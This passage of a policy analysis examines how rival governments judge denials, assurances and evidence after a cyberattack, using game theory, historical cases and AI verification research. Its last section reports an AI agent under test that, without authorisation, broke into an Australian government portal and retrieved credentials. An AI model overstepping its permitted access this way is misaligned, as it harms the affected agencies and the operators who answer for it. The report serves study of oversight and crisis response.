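|---|---|---|---|
| TV5Monde | 1 day | 62 days | 3½ years (Britain) |
| Olympic Destroyer | 4 days | 15 days | 2 years and 8 months |
| Turla (counted from January 2018) | Not public | 17 months | 21 months |

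Chichester's word "ultimately" covers all these delays. A government that had to choose its response within 24 hours would have had none of the answers in the table and only one of the doubts. Nasr's remark about the bad Arabic gave French officials good reason to keep an open mind about whether Islamic State was responsible, but no reason to call Moscow.

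## Deciding how much a rival's message is worth

A government that has to respond to an attack within a day may have little evidence except the rival's answer. In the power-failure example, the neighbour would probably deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty.

Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because sending it does the sender no harm in itself, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is a message or act that a liar would lose too much by imitating. Cheap talk can still inform the receiver when the sender would be worse off if a lie were believed.

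### When free messages are informative

In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) describes an employer who can't check applicants' claims about their flying experience. Suppose the employer is hiring a pilot and a flight steward, and the pilot's job is better. Someone who has never flown a plane still has a good reason to tell the truth, since a successful lie would put them in charge of one.

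The applicant and the employer both want to avoid a crash, but rival governments usually have less in common. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed what a sender will reveal when its interests only partly match the receiver's. The sender won't give an exact figure, but it may truthfully give a range that contains it. Its messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

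Suppose the neighbour has agreed to shut down the rented servers. The neighbour knows how long this will take, but the victim knows only that any time from zero to ten hours is equally likely. The victim wants to wait exactly as long as the shutdown takes before cutting the data cables between the two countries. The neighbour wants it to wait an hour longer, to be safe. Both consider cutting too late as bad as cutting too early.

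If the victim believed exact figures, the neighbour would add an hour to each one. The victim would then subtract an hour, the neighbour would add two, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But the neighbour can credibly say whether the job will take more or less than three hours. If it says "less", the victim waits 1.5 hours, the middle of that range. If it says "more", the victim waits 6.5 hours.

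A neighbour that needs exactly three hours would like the victim to wait for four. The first answer leads to a wait 2.5 hours shorter than that and the second to one 2.5 hours longer, so the neighbour has no reason to prefer either. A neighbour that needs less time does better with the first answer, and one that needs more does better with the second, so neither gains by lying. If the neighbour wanted the victim to wait at least 2.5 hours longer than necessary, its estimate would be useless.

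Talk is also useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explain. Two governments that both fear a war share an interest in avoiding it, but they may still be unable to believe each other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows why with a model in which a state announces what it would fight for, its rival can then seize part of a disputed territory, and the state can accept the loss or fight. If a tough announcement made the rival take less, every government would make one, including those with no intention of fighting. The rival therefore learns nothing from the announcement.

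The general condition is simple: a message carries no information if an honest sender and a liar are equally likely to send it.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbour is guilty, and that an innocent government would always deny responsibility. The value of a denial then depends on how often guilty governments make one. If the share that do is d, then:

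P(guilty, given a denial) = 0.5d / (0.5d + 0.5) = d / (1 + d)

The table applies this to 100 incidents, in which 50 of the neighbours are guilty.

| Guilty governments that deny | Denials the victim hears | False denials | Chance of guilt after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 90 | 40 | 44% |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 20% | 60 | 10 | 17% |

A denial is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless guilty governments often do not make one. In this example, a missing denial would prove guilt, but real innocent governments may stay silent, as Iran might have done in the Turla case. If 80% of innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones deny responsibility, a denial leaves the victim's estimate at 50%.

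How often a guilty government lies will depend partly on the chance of exposure and the size of the penalty. Suppose a successful denial saves the government from sanctions that would cost it 10 units, and that exposure would bring a penalty of 30 and no saving. On average, it then gains by lying if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If exposure comes two years later, the government has already benefited from avoiding sanctions, so it gains by lying up to a 33% chance. If the penalty has also shrunk to less than 10 by then, it gains even if exposure is certain. Formal attribution can take years, as it did after the Olympic Destroyer attack, so a leader who lies about a cyberattack may be out of office before anyone proves the lie.

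The victim could make lying less attractive by promising a milder response to a government that quickly admits responsibility and stops the attack. It could also ask a narrow question, such as whether a particular military unit rented a particular server. A false answer is easier to expose than a general denial, though the question reveals more of what the victim knows.

The value of a reply also depends on who gives it, because an official who knows nothing about the operation will sincerely deny involvement whether or not the government is responsible. A government that has lost control of its own attack may want help more than it wants to avoid blame, which could make it more willing to admit what happened.

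### The Soviet assurances of 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 4 September its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that Moscow would not place offensive weapons there. A week later the Soviet news agency TASS published a government statement that the arms going to Cuba were purely defensive, and that Moscow had no need to move its missiles to any other country. The first missiles reached Cuba that month. In early October Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer whom the Kennedys used as a private contact, brought another message from Khrushchev that the weapons were defensive.

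An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy and repeated that Soviet aid was for Cuba's defence. Kennedy didn't mention the photographs because he had not yet chosen a response and didn't want Moscow to know what he had seen.

This puts Moscow in the top row of the table, since it denied the deployment whenever the subject came up. Kennedy had publicly warned in September that offensive missiles in Cuba would have grave consequences, which gave Khrushchev a strong reason to hide them until they were ready. An honest Soviet government would have given the same assurances.

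Sending the assurance by several routes didn't make it more reliable. Dobrynin later wrote that his own government hadn't told him about the missiles, and Bolshakov apparently didn't know about them either. Americans who judged the two men to be sincere may well have been right and still been misled about the missiles. Soviet leaders could also defend the word "defensive" by saying that the missiles were meant to deter an American invasion.

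The lie did hurt the Soviet Union. When Kennedy revealed the missiles on television on 22 October, he quoted the TASS statement and Gromyko and called both false. That probably helped Washington win its allies' support for a naval blockade.

### The message of 31 October 2016

In 2016 Russian military hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party, and websites published them during the American presidential campaign. Someone also scanned several states' election systems for weaknesses. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes a series of American warnings to Moscow. President Obama delivered one to Putin in person in Hangzhou, China, on 5 September. On 7 October American agencies publicly blamed the Russian government for the email thefts, but said they could not yet attribute the scanning to it.

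On 31 October, eight days before the vote, Washington sent a message over the nuclear-centre link that the two governments had cleared for cyber incidents in 2013. In *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*, published by The Daily Beast, Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said officials had agreed on the wording and put it into a template both governments had approved. Former White House staff said that discussions about when and how to contact Russia had taken weeks.

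The message referred to the 7 October statement and the scanning of state election systems, according to the Senate committee. NBC News quoted another part: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The message added that Washington would hold Russia to those standards. But a senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it set no clear limit and named no consequences.

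The White House had several other ways to reach Moscow. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) argues that the cybersecurity link was meant for technical information about intrusions, and that a call between foreign ministers would have been better for a political warning. Officials may have preferred a written message because every word mattered, and they may have thought the leaders' hotline was too dramatic. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the Senate committee that using the link answered Russia's frequent complaint that Washington was not raising such matters through official channels. She thought the warning itself had already been delivered in Hangzhou.

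Accounts of Russia's answer differ. Daniel said it took a couple of days and amounted to "We need more information", and that communication ended there. The Senate committee counted eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. It found that Washington did send more technical information, and that Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it.

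Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, gave Moscow's version to the newspaper Kommersant. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017), he said the first request was vague and repeated press reports, while a second, in early 2017, listed specific internet addresses. He said Russia had answered fully and Washington had not followed up. If the second request came in 2017, Daniel may have been describing only the exchange before the election.

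Obama administration officials thought their warnings had worked. Emptywheel's *Obama's Response to Russia's Hack* quotes Obama saying in December 2016 that he had told Putin to "cut it out" and that "we did not see further tampering of the election process". Rice told the Senate committee that Russia could have done more and chose not to, which suggested some deterrent effect, though she said nobody could be completely sure.

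The committee was less convinced, concluding that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity". Investigators found that Russian military hackers had examined county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October. Days before the election, the hackers sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organisations in Florida.

The later discoveries show that Russia didn't stop, but not what it would have done without the warnings. The officials' case also rests mainly on the conversation in Hangzhou. By the time the hotline message went out, Moscow had already heard several warnings and the election was only days away, so there is little reason to think the message made much difference.

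Washington could learn almost nothing from Russia's denial. Putin and the head of Russia's security service had already denied interfering, and Moscow had every reason to deny it again. A request for more information was just as hard to interpret, because an innocent government given a vague message would ask for details too.

### Using a channel to deceive

A dishonest government could use a crisis channel to buy time. In the power-failure example, a guilty neighbour might promise an inquiry and ask for two days of restraint while its hackers finish their work in a second network. The Soviet assurances of 1962 are a documented case of this tactic. No hotline existed yet, so Moscow used diplomats and a private contact. The victim can limit the damage by setting a deadline and defending its networks while it waits.

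A guilty government could also ask questions to learn what the victim has detected, such as which servers it has traced. Moscow's request for more information in 2016 would have served this purpose. No public evidence shows that Moscow asked for this reason, so the tactic remains hypothetical for cyber channels. Kennedy's silence in front of Gromyko shows that leaders worry about revealing what they have detected.

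The 2016 exchange later became the subject of a public argument. Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US* reports that Nikolai Murashov, a deputy head of Russia's centre for computer incidents, offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed. Washington refused. In The Jakarta Post's *How absurd Russia's cyberattack on US* (2019), Russia's special representative for information security wrote that the Americans had called the material sensitive, and suggested that they were really unsure of their case.

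This is a documented attempt to shape the record for other countries, but not necessarily a dishonest one. The letters might support Moscow's claim that it answered the technical questions, though publishing them might also have embarrassed Moscow. American officials had already leaked parts of the exchange to NBC, so Moscow was not the first to use it in public. Both governments now have reason to write their messages with outside readers in mind, which makes frank admissions less likely.

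A rival could also try to split a coalition. The neighbour might tell the victim that it will cooperate only if the victim's allies are kept out, or privately offer one ally evidence it withholds from the others. This use of a cyber crisis channel is hypothetical, but it has a possible precedent in ordinary diplomacy. In March 1952, as West Germany was preparing to join a Western European army, Stalin offered the Western powers a reunified and neutral Germany. Western governments treated the offer as an attempt to divide them, and historians still disagree about whether he meant it.

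### Reasons to distrust a channel

Sceptics conclude that a hotline between cyber rivals is mainly a tool for deception. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) accepts that a malicious government could use one to spread false information or prepare a surprise. He cites Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who warns that hotlines can be used for propaganda and deception and might even make a crisis worse. He also quotes a Chatham House study, according to which hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved.

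This objection is stronger for cyber operations because they depend on secrecy. A government that admits to one intrusion may help the victim find others, so even a government that wants calm has a reason to lie. Luke Dembosky, who spent nearly three years in Moscow as the US Justice Department's cyber attaché, told The Daily Beast that hotlines would fail without some trust between the United States and Russia. He said the two countries cooperated little or not at all on everyday cases.

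A sincere message can damage trust too. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 hotline messages. When President Lyndon Johnson passed on information that Israel had stopped fighting in Syria, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that it was "not borne out". Miller points out that Johnson at times seemed either uninformed or dishonest. Kosygin then threatened military action, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The move was a credible signal because it risked a clash that a bluffing president would have wanted to avoid.

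Even so, Miller considers hotlines worthwhile insurance. He argues that their effect depends on how leaders use them, and that governments may sometimes need to explain themselves urgently.

### Why some messages are still credible

One answer to the sceptics is that governments deal with each other repeatedly. Trager describes Anne Sartori's argument that states hesitate to bluff in private because a rival that catches them will not believe their later messages. Fearon also notes that his result changes if two states interact often enough, in similar situations, to build reputations. Other scholars doubt that leaders pay much attention to a rival's past behaviour. The argument also requires the rival to discover the bluff, which may take years in a cyber case.

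A statement can be more credible if the leader making it would lose support at home for going back on it. Fearon includes public commitments that are politically damaging to break among the ways to send a costly signal, along with building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and supporting forces abroad. A president who announces on television that no more attacks will come from the country's territory will look weak or dishonest if one does, a risk that a private message doesn't carry. Voters may be willing to forgive a leader for lying to a rival about spying, so public statements are probably more useful as signals when they promise no future attacks than when they deny past ones. The drawback of public commitments is that they make it harder for leaders to back down.

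Trager shows that private words can convince even when no one stakes a reputation on them. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not promise to stay neutral. Russia believed this and from then on expected Germany to support Austria. The reply was only words, but it put Germany's friendship with Russia at risk. Germany would have had no reason to take that risk if it hadn't cared about Austria.

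By this reasoning, threats and admissions are easier to believe than denials. A government that falsely threatens to retaliate may lead its rival to prepare for a fight, while one that falsely claims innocence may escape punishment. Silence also calls for caution, because in Trager's model a state that is determined to fight may hide this to catch its rival unprepared, even when speaking up would have prevented the war.

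An outsider can sometimes vouch for the accused. In Andrew Kydd's model of mediation, which Trager cites, a mediator that cares only about peace has little credibility, because it has a reason to say whatever will make one side give way. A mediator that favours one side can more easily persuade that side to back down. In the power-failure example, the victim would have more reason to believe its neighbour was innocent if its own closest ally said so, because that ally would gain nothing by protecting the neighbour.

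A shared fear of a mistake is probably the strongest reason to believe a rival during a crisis. When American forces went on alert on 11 September 2001, Washington told the Russian defence ministry over the nuclear-centre link that the alert was "not directed at Russia", according to Time. A government planning a surprise attack might have sent the same message, but Moscow could see the burning buildings on television, and neither side wanted Russian forces to raise their own alert in response.

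The missile crisis ended partly with a private promise. On 27 October 1962, less than two weeks after the U-2 photographs exposed the Soviet lies, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey within a few months. The Americans refused to put this in writing. Khrushchev had little power to enforce the promise, although he could have embarrassed President Kennedy by revealing it. The United States had removed the missiles by the following April.

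A cyber channel is therefore more likely to carry a believable message about stopping a spreading attack that threatens both countries than a believable denial of espionage. Regular contact could help with the first kind of message, because a response team that has sent its counterpart 200 accurate warnings has a reputation to lose if the next one is a lie. Teams that haven't spoken for years have much less to lose. Khramov said in December 2025 that Russian and American cooperation against cyber criminals had stopped in 2022 but could resume, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025).

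## Checking a denial or an assurance

A government that doubts its rival's word can ask for claims it can check. In the power-failure example, the neighbour might say that it has switched off the three rented servers, that police have arrested the man who rented them, and that nobody in its armed forces or intelligence services ordered the attack. The victim can test the claim about the servers within minutes and the claim about the arrest within days, but it will probably never be able to confirm that nobody gave an order.

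### Why a denial is hard to prove

A single written order could disprove the neighbour's denial, but to prove the denial, the neighbour would have to open every office, phone and computer where someone might have given an order. Even then, the victim would still wonder about unrecorded conversations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. It excludes agreements that are only about intentions, because other states can check only what they can observe.

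Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, analyses a similar problem with the records that companies keep about their AI agents. An auditor can reject a claim after finding one genuine exception, but can support it only with evidence that the records cover every relevant action. Suppose the neighbour's army keeps the only log of its own connections. The log would look the same whether soldiers had never connected to the rented servers or had connected without recording it, so Zhao would call the army's denial "undecidable".

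Zhao proposes settling which rule applies, which actions and period are in question, which records will be used and who writes them, and how those records will decide the matter before anyone looks at the evidence. The neighbour could replace its general denial with a narrower one, such as "no computer on our army's networks connected to these servers in the past 30 days". The victim could then compare the army's log with the hosting company's records. But the narrower denial doesn't cover a soldier working from a rented flat, and the hosting company may not be independent of the government.

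Claims about what is happening now are easier to check. The victim's engineers can see in their own records whether traffic from the servers has stopped, although it would also stop if the attack had finished or moved elsewhere. They can check whether a server is off by trying to reach it from several countries, in case the neighbour has only blocked the victim's addresses. If attacks resume, the neighbour may still have been honest. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) warns about "spoilers", third parties who want a conflict to continue.

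### Six kinds of proof

The table lists types of proof roughly in order, from the weakest and easiest to provide to the strongest and hardest to provide. The order can vary by case, since a log from a neutral country may be stronger proof than the arrest of a scapegoat.

| Proof | What it can establish | How someone could fake it | What the giver exposes | What the asker exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
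| Logs | Which machines connected, and when | Leave out entries, or attack from a machine the log doesn't cover | The layout of its networks, and perhaps other operations | Which connections it has traced |
| Malware samples | That the same program was on both sides' machines | Plant the program or alter the copy | Its own infected machines or hacking tools | Which files it has found |
| Seized servers | What the attackers stored and which accounts they used | Wipe or edit the disks first | Other customers' data and police methods | Which servers matter to its investigation |
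| Joint forensics | That both governments are examining the same evidence | Doctor the machine before the visitors arrive | Weaknesses in the networks the visitors see | Its investigators' methods |
| Arrests | That the state can find suspects and is willing to act | Arrest minor figures, or free the suspects later | Informants, and suspects who may know state secrets | The names it has, and perhaps how it got them |
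| Neutral investigator | That neither government wrote the finding | Withhold evidence from the investigator | Sensitive records, to outsiders who might leak them | Its own evidence, to the same outsiders |

Logs are more useful if a government prepares them before a crisis. It could record every connection into or out of its military and intelligence networks, noting the time, the network at the other end and the amount of data, but not the contents. Each entry would include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone later changed an entry, it would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. If the victim had recorded a connection from those networks that was missing from the log, the victim would know the log was incomplete.

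A chain of fingerprints protects only what somebody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs that an AI agent's software kept about itself. The chain revealed none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

State hackers can also work from rented computers abroad, which would leave the military log clean. Suppose 95% of innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones could produce a clean log. Seeing one would lower the victim's estimate of guilt only from 50% to about 46%. Signs on a server's disk that a criminal gang controlled it might be much stronger evidence of innocence. If investigators would find such signs in 60% of cases where the government was innocent and 10% where it was guilty, finding them would lower the estimate from 50% to about 14%.

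A joint examination makes the disk harder to fake. Engineers from both countries would watch someone copy it, calculate the copy's fingerprint and each take a copy home, so neither government could later change its copy unnoticed. The neighbour could still have deleted evidence from the disk before the copying began, so the victim has reason to ask for copying to start at once, with its own engineers watching by video if they can't travel in time.

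Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. A connection log that shows the neighbour did not attack the grid might also reveal that it is spying on somebody else. The neighbour could remove the addresses of individual machines and leave only their networks, or show the full log to a neutral expert. Either step would protect some secrets but give the victim less to examine for itself.

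### The REvil arrests

On 14 January 2022, Russia gave the United States an assurance backed by arrests. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had broken up REvil, a ransomware gang whose July 2021 attack through the software company Kaseya had hit more than 1,000 businesses.

The FSB said it had acted on a request from American agencies, which had supplied information about the REvil gang's leader, according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*. Officers searched 25 addresses and detained 14 people, according to Reuters' *Russia takes down REvil hacking group at U.S. request* (2022). They also seized cash, cryptocurrency, computers and cars worth more than 426 million roubles ($5.6 million), according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang*. A senior American official said one of the detainees was responsible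 for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States.

Washington could confirm the arrests more easily than the FSB's claim to have eliminated REvil's infrastructure. An absence of new REvil attacks would have been weak evidence for that claim, because the United States and other countries had already forced the gang's servers offline in October 2021.

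The timing suggested that Moscow wanted something in return. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that many experts thought Moscow was trying to ease tension over the 100,000 troops it had stationed near Ukraine. On the day of the announcement, Ukraine was dealing with a cyberattack that had shut down government websites, although Reuters said there was no indication that the events were related. The announcement also came more than six months after the Kaseya attack. Police need time to investigate 14 people, but the FSB may also have been waiting for a useful moment.

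Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and cooperation against cyber criminals stopped that year, but the prosecutions continued. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four REvil members to between four and a half and six years, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. In June 2025 a court convicted four more of fraud and computer crimes, mainly against Americans. It sentenced them to five years but released them for time already served, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

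The suspects' years in custody are good evidence that the arrests were more than a show for Washington. They also make it harder for Moscow to claim it can't find such gangs. But they don't show whether Russian officials had protected REvil before January 2022, and they gave Washington no assurance that Moscow would act against the next gang.

### When an AI model carried out the attack

If the AI agent that opened the breakers used a hosted model, the provider may have better evidence than either government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026. Each request produces a record of the tokens used, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and the companies can link requests to a customer's account. These records could show that an account was busy during the attack, but a front company or a thief might have been using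 it.

Investigators have to ask AI companies for their records quickly. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models. According to Mandiant's figures, spies often go unnoticed for longer than that, so the early records could be gone before the victim starts to look.

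Some companies also sign their records of an agent's steps so that they can detect later changes. Outsiders can't yet verify these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool use and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Such a log could help investigators see what the operator had asked for. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao notes that this duty starts in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Hackers who run their own agents can turn the logging off.

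The neighbour might instead try to prove that its own data centres didn't run the attack. Researchers have developed methods for this, mainly for treaties on AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking the work a state declares and making sure it isn't hiding other work or computers. They think governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers with little preparation, but that monitoring devices and security features in chips need much more research.

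Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes attaching network taps to existing data centres and rerunning some of the work to check that it matches what the owner declared. Each government would supply computers it trusts for the reruns, and the two would compare results. In a discussion of the idea, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a critic objected that a government could build a secret data centre. The respondent agreed that this was a very important problem but left it out of the proposal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) does not address undeclared computers either.

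These proposals are also poorly suited to cyberattacks because they are meant for much larger computing jobs. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of AI chips running for several months. The AI agents in the British tests needed far less computing power, and a government could hide such a small job among a data centre's ordinary work.

The methods differ greatly in how ready they are.

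| Method | Status in 2026 | Possible use after a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Provider usage records | In commercial use | Link an account to requests made during the attack |
| Signed agent logs | In commercial use, but outsiders can't verify them | Detect changes to the steps the provider recorded |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible with little preparation | Learn who gave the agent its instructions |
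| Inspection of data centres | Possible if the host government agrees | See what equipment a known site contains |
| Secure hardware that certifies which model ran | Exists, but the big providers don't offer it with their models | Confirm which model produced an output |
| Measuring the current a chip draws | Researchers have tested it on one type of chip | Check whether a chip is doing the declared kind of work |
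| Network taps and reruns | Proposal | Check the work a data centre declared |
| Mathematical proof of which model produced an output | Needs roughly 5 to 10 years of research | Confirm the model without revealing its design |

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test of electrical current. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. Governments would have to agree on access beforehand, because a state under suspicion is unlikely to open its data centres to a rival within hours.

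Ansari found that 15 of 20 methods for overseeing deployed AI models already had commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Harack and colleagues think that five years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable. They are less confident about agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which they consider unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after the same effort. American and Chinese researchers have begun to work together on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that finding arrangements both countries accept will take further research and testing.

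Outside evaluators could help by examining the agent's instructions and logs and running it on a copy of the victim's network. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace external oversight. The evaluators would still need to confirm that they had received the model, tools and instructions the attackers used. Even then, the agent might behave differently on another run.

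### An independent attribution body

Because each government may distrust the other's evidence, researchers and companies have proposed an international body to investigate cyberattacks. In 2017 *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND report by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, suggested a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Its members would be technical experts from universities and technology companies, and specialists in law and policy, according to the Internet Governance Project. They would choose cases by a transparent procedure and track attackers' campaigns over time. RAND wanted the body to be independent of governments, unlike earlier proposals from Microsoft and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

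A rival could dismiss an accusation from Washington more easily than a finding by scientists from several countries. But a scientific body with no government members could not seize a server or order a bank to reveal who paid for it, and it would rarely see the intelligence that connects hackers to a sponsor. If governments joined to provide those powers and that intelligence, the accused state's allies could delay or weaken the report. Experts from technology companies might also have customers among the victims or suspects.

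Governments may not want such a body in any case. A government that makes its own attributions can choose when to accuse a rival and when to keep quiet, and it loses that choice once an independent panel publishes its findings. Governments that want an accusation to be more credible can make it together. *Re-ordering accountability* distinguishes four forms of joint attribution, from national statements issued at the same time to packages of joint action. The accused state can still dismiss a joint statement as the work of a hostile alliance.

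A body with a narrower job might be more acceptable. UNIDIR (2023) separates the factual side of attribution from the legal and political sides, and neutral experts could stick to the facts, leaving the victim to decide whom to blame. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did this after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018. It confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had used it. After a cyberattack, experts could confirm that two copies of a disk match, or that connections are missing from a log, without asking either government for its intelligence.

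### An hour, a day and a month

After the power failure, the victim could ask for evidence, starting with what it can check soonest. Within an hour of the neighbour's reply, the victim's engineers can see whether the traffic has stopped, try to reach the servers from several countries, and compare any malware sample with files from their own substations. These checks give them some idea of whether the neighbour is helping now, but not whether it was behind the attack.

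Within a day, the neighbour can copy the servers' disks, hand over the rental records and perhaps detain the person who rented the servers. If the attackers used a hosted AI model, the provider can preserve the account's records and, if its lawyers agree, confirm whether the account was active during the attack. The victim can also compare its own connection logs with the neighbour's, if the neighbour was keeping logs before the crisis.

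In a month, investigators may have time to do joint forensics, interview people and trace payments through several countries, if those countries cooperate. They might then know who launched the agent, but not whether an official approved it.

Leaders who have to choose a response after 24 hours won't have the forensic results. But they can find out whether the neighbour copied the disks promptly and let the victim's engineers watch. If the neighbour waited until the next morning, someone may have wiped the disks overnight, and a month of forensic work may not recover what was on them.

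## Reporting that an AI agent acted without orders

When the neighbouring government investigates the power failure, it may find that an AI agent from one of its own laboratories sent the commands, and that nobody there told the agent to touch a foreign grid. It would have to decide whether to admit this, and the victim would have to decide whether to believe it. A loss-of-control claim is a statement that an AI agent acted without its operator's orders or knowledge. In the best-documented example so far, a company, OpenAI, made the claim to the government of a friendly country.

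### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing got into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it took steps that nobody at the company had authorised and reached non-public files at Services Australia, the agency that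 runs the portal.

In November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except for the final date, which comes from the prime minister's announcement.

| Step | Date in Australia | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) | – |
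| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| Staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| Staff confirm the flaw in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 days |

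The chain took 97 days, and the Australian government heard nothing from OpenAI for the first 83. The case surfaced in a review that OpenAI began after its agents intruded on Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July 2026.

The longest delay was the first 54 days, before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report. Australia had not noticed the intruder either, as security researcher Ax Sharma pointed out in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. A legal reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, because such deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The European Union, for example, gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. A rule like that would have brought OpenAI's email forward by about 26 days but would not have changed the other 71. To shorten the first 54 days, OpenAI would have had to watch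 its agents while they were running.

The nine days inside the Australian government are more relevant to crisis channels. OpenAI wrote to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The email arrived in the middle of the night in Canberra, when it was 9:42 a.m. the previous day in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Staff checked the inbox daily but missed the email on the first day. They found it on a Friday afternoon and began testing the flaw on Monday. The agency's security centre operates around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case overnight once they had it. The UN gives the contacts in its directory 24 hours to answer a test message. Services Australia found OpenAI's email eleven and a half hours after that limit would have passed.

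Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre about the breach on 15 September, but the national cyber security coordinator, whose job is to manage such incidents across government, heard only when the prime minister's office did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was about to attend the UN General Assembly in New York, and he disclosed the breach at a press conference there. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reported his address to the UN the next day. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

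### What OpenAI and Australia disagreed about

Albanese objected to the delay and the public mailbox. He said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company took "way too long" to inform his government (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI first responded publicly by saying that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical help (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

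Four days later it apologised in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Human Resources Director's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give each agency a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This is a respectable reason for waiting, since a hasty notice may be wrong and a company that reviews billions of agent runs could overwhelm other organisations' security teams with false alarms. But the email OpenAI sent after waiting was still wrong. It said on 10 September that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but on 28 September OpenAI said the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email would have had little reason to change its passwords.

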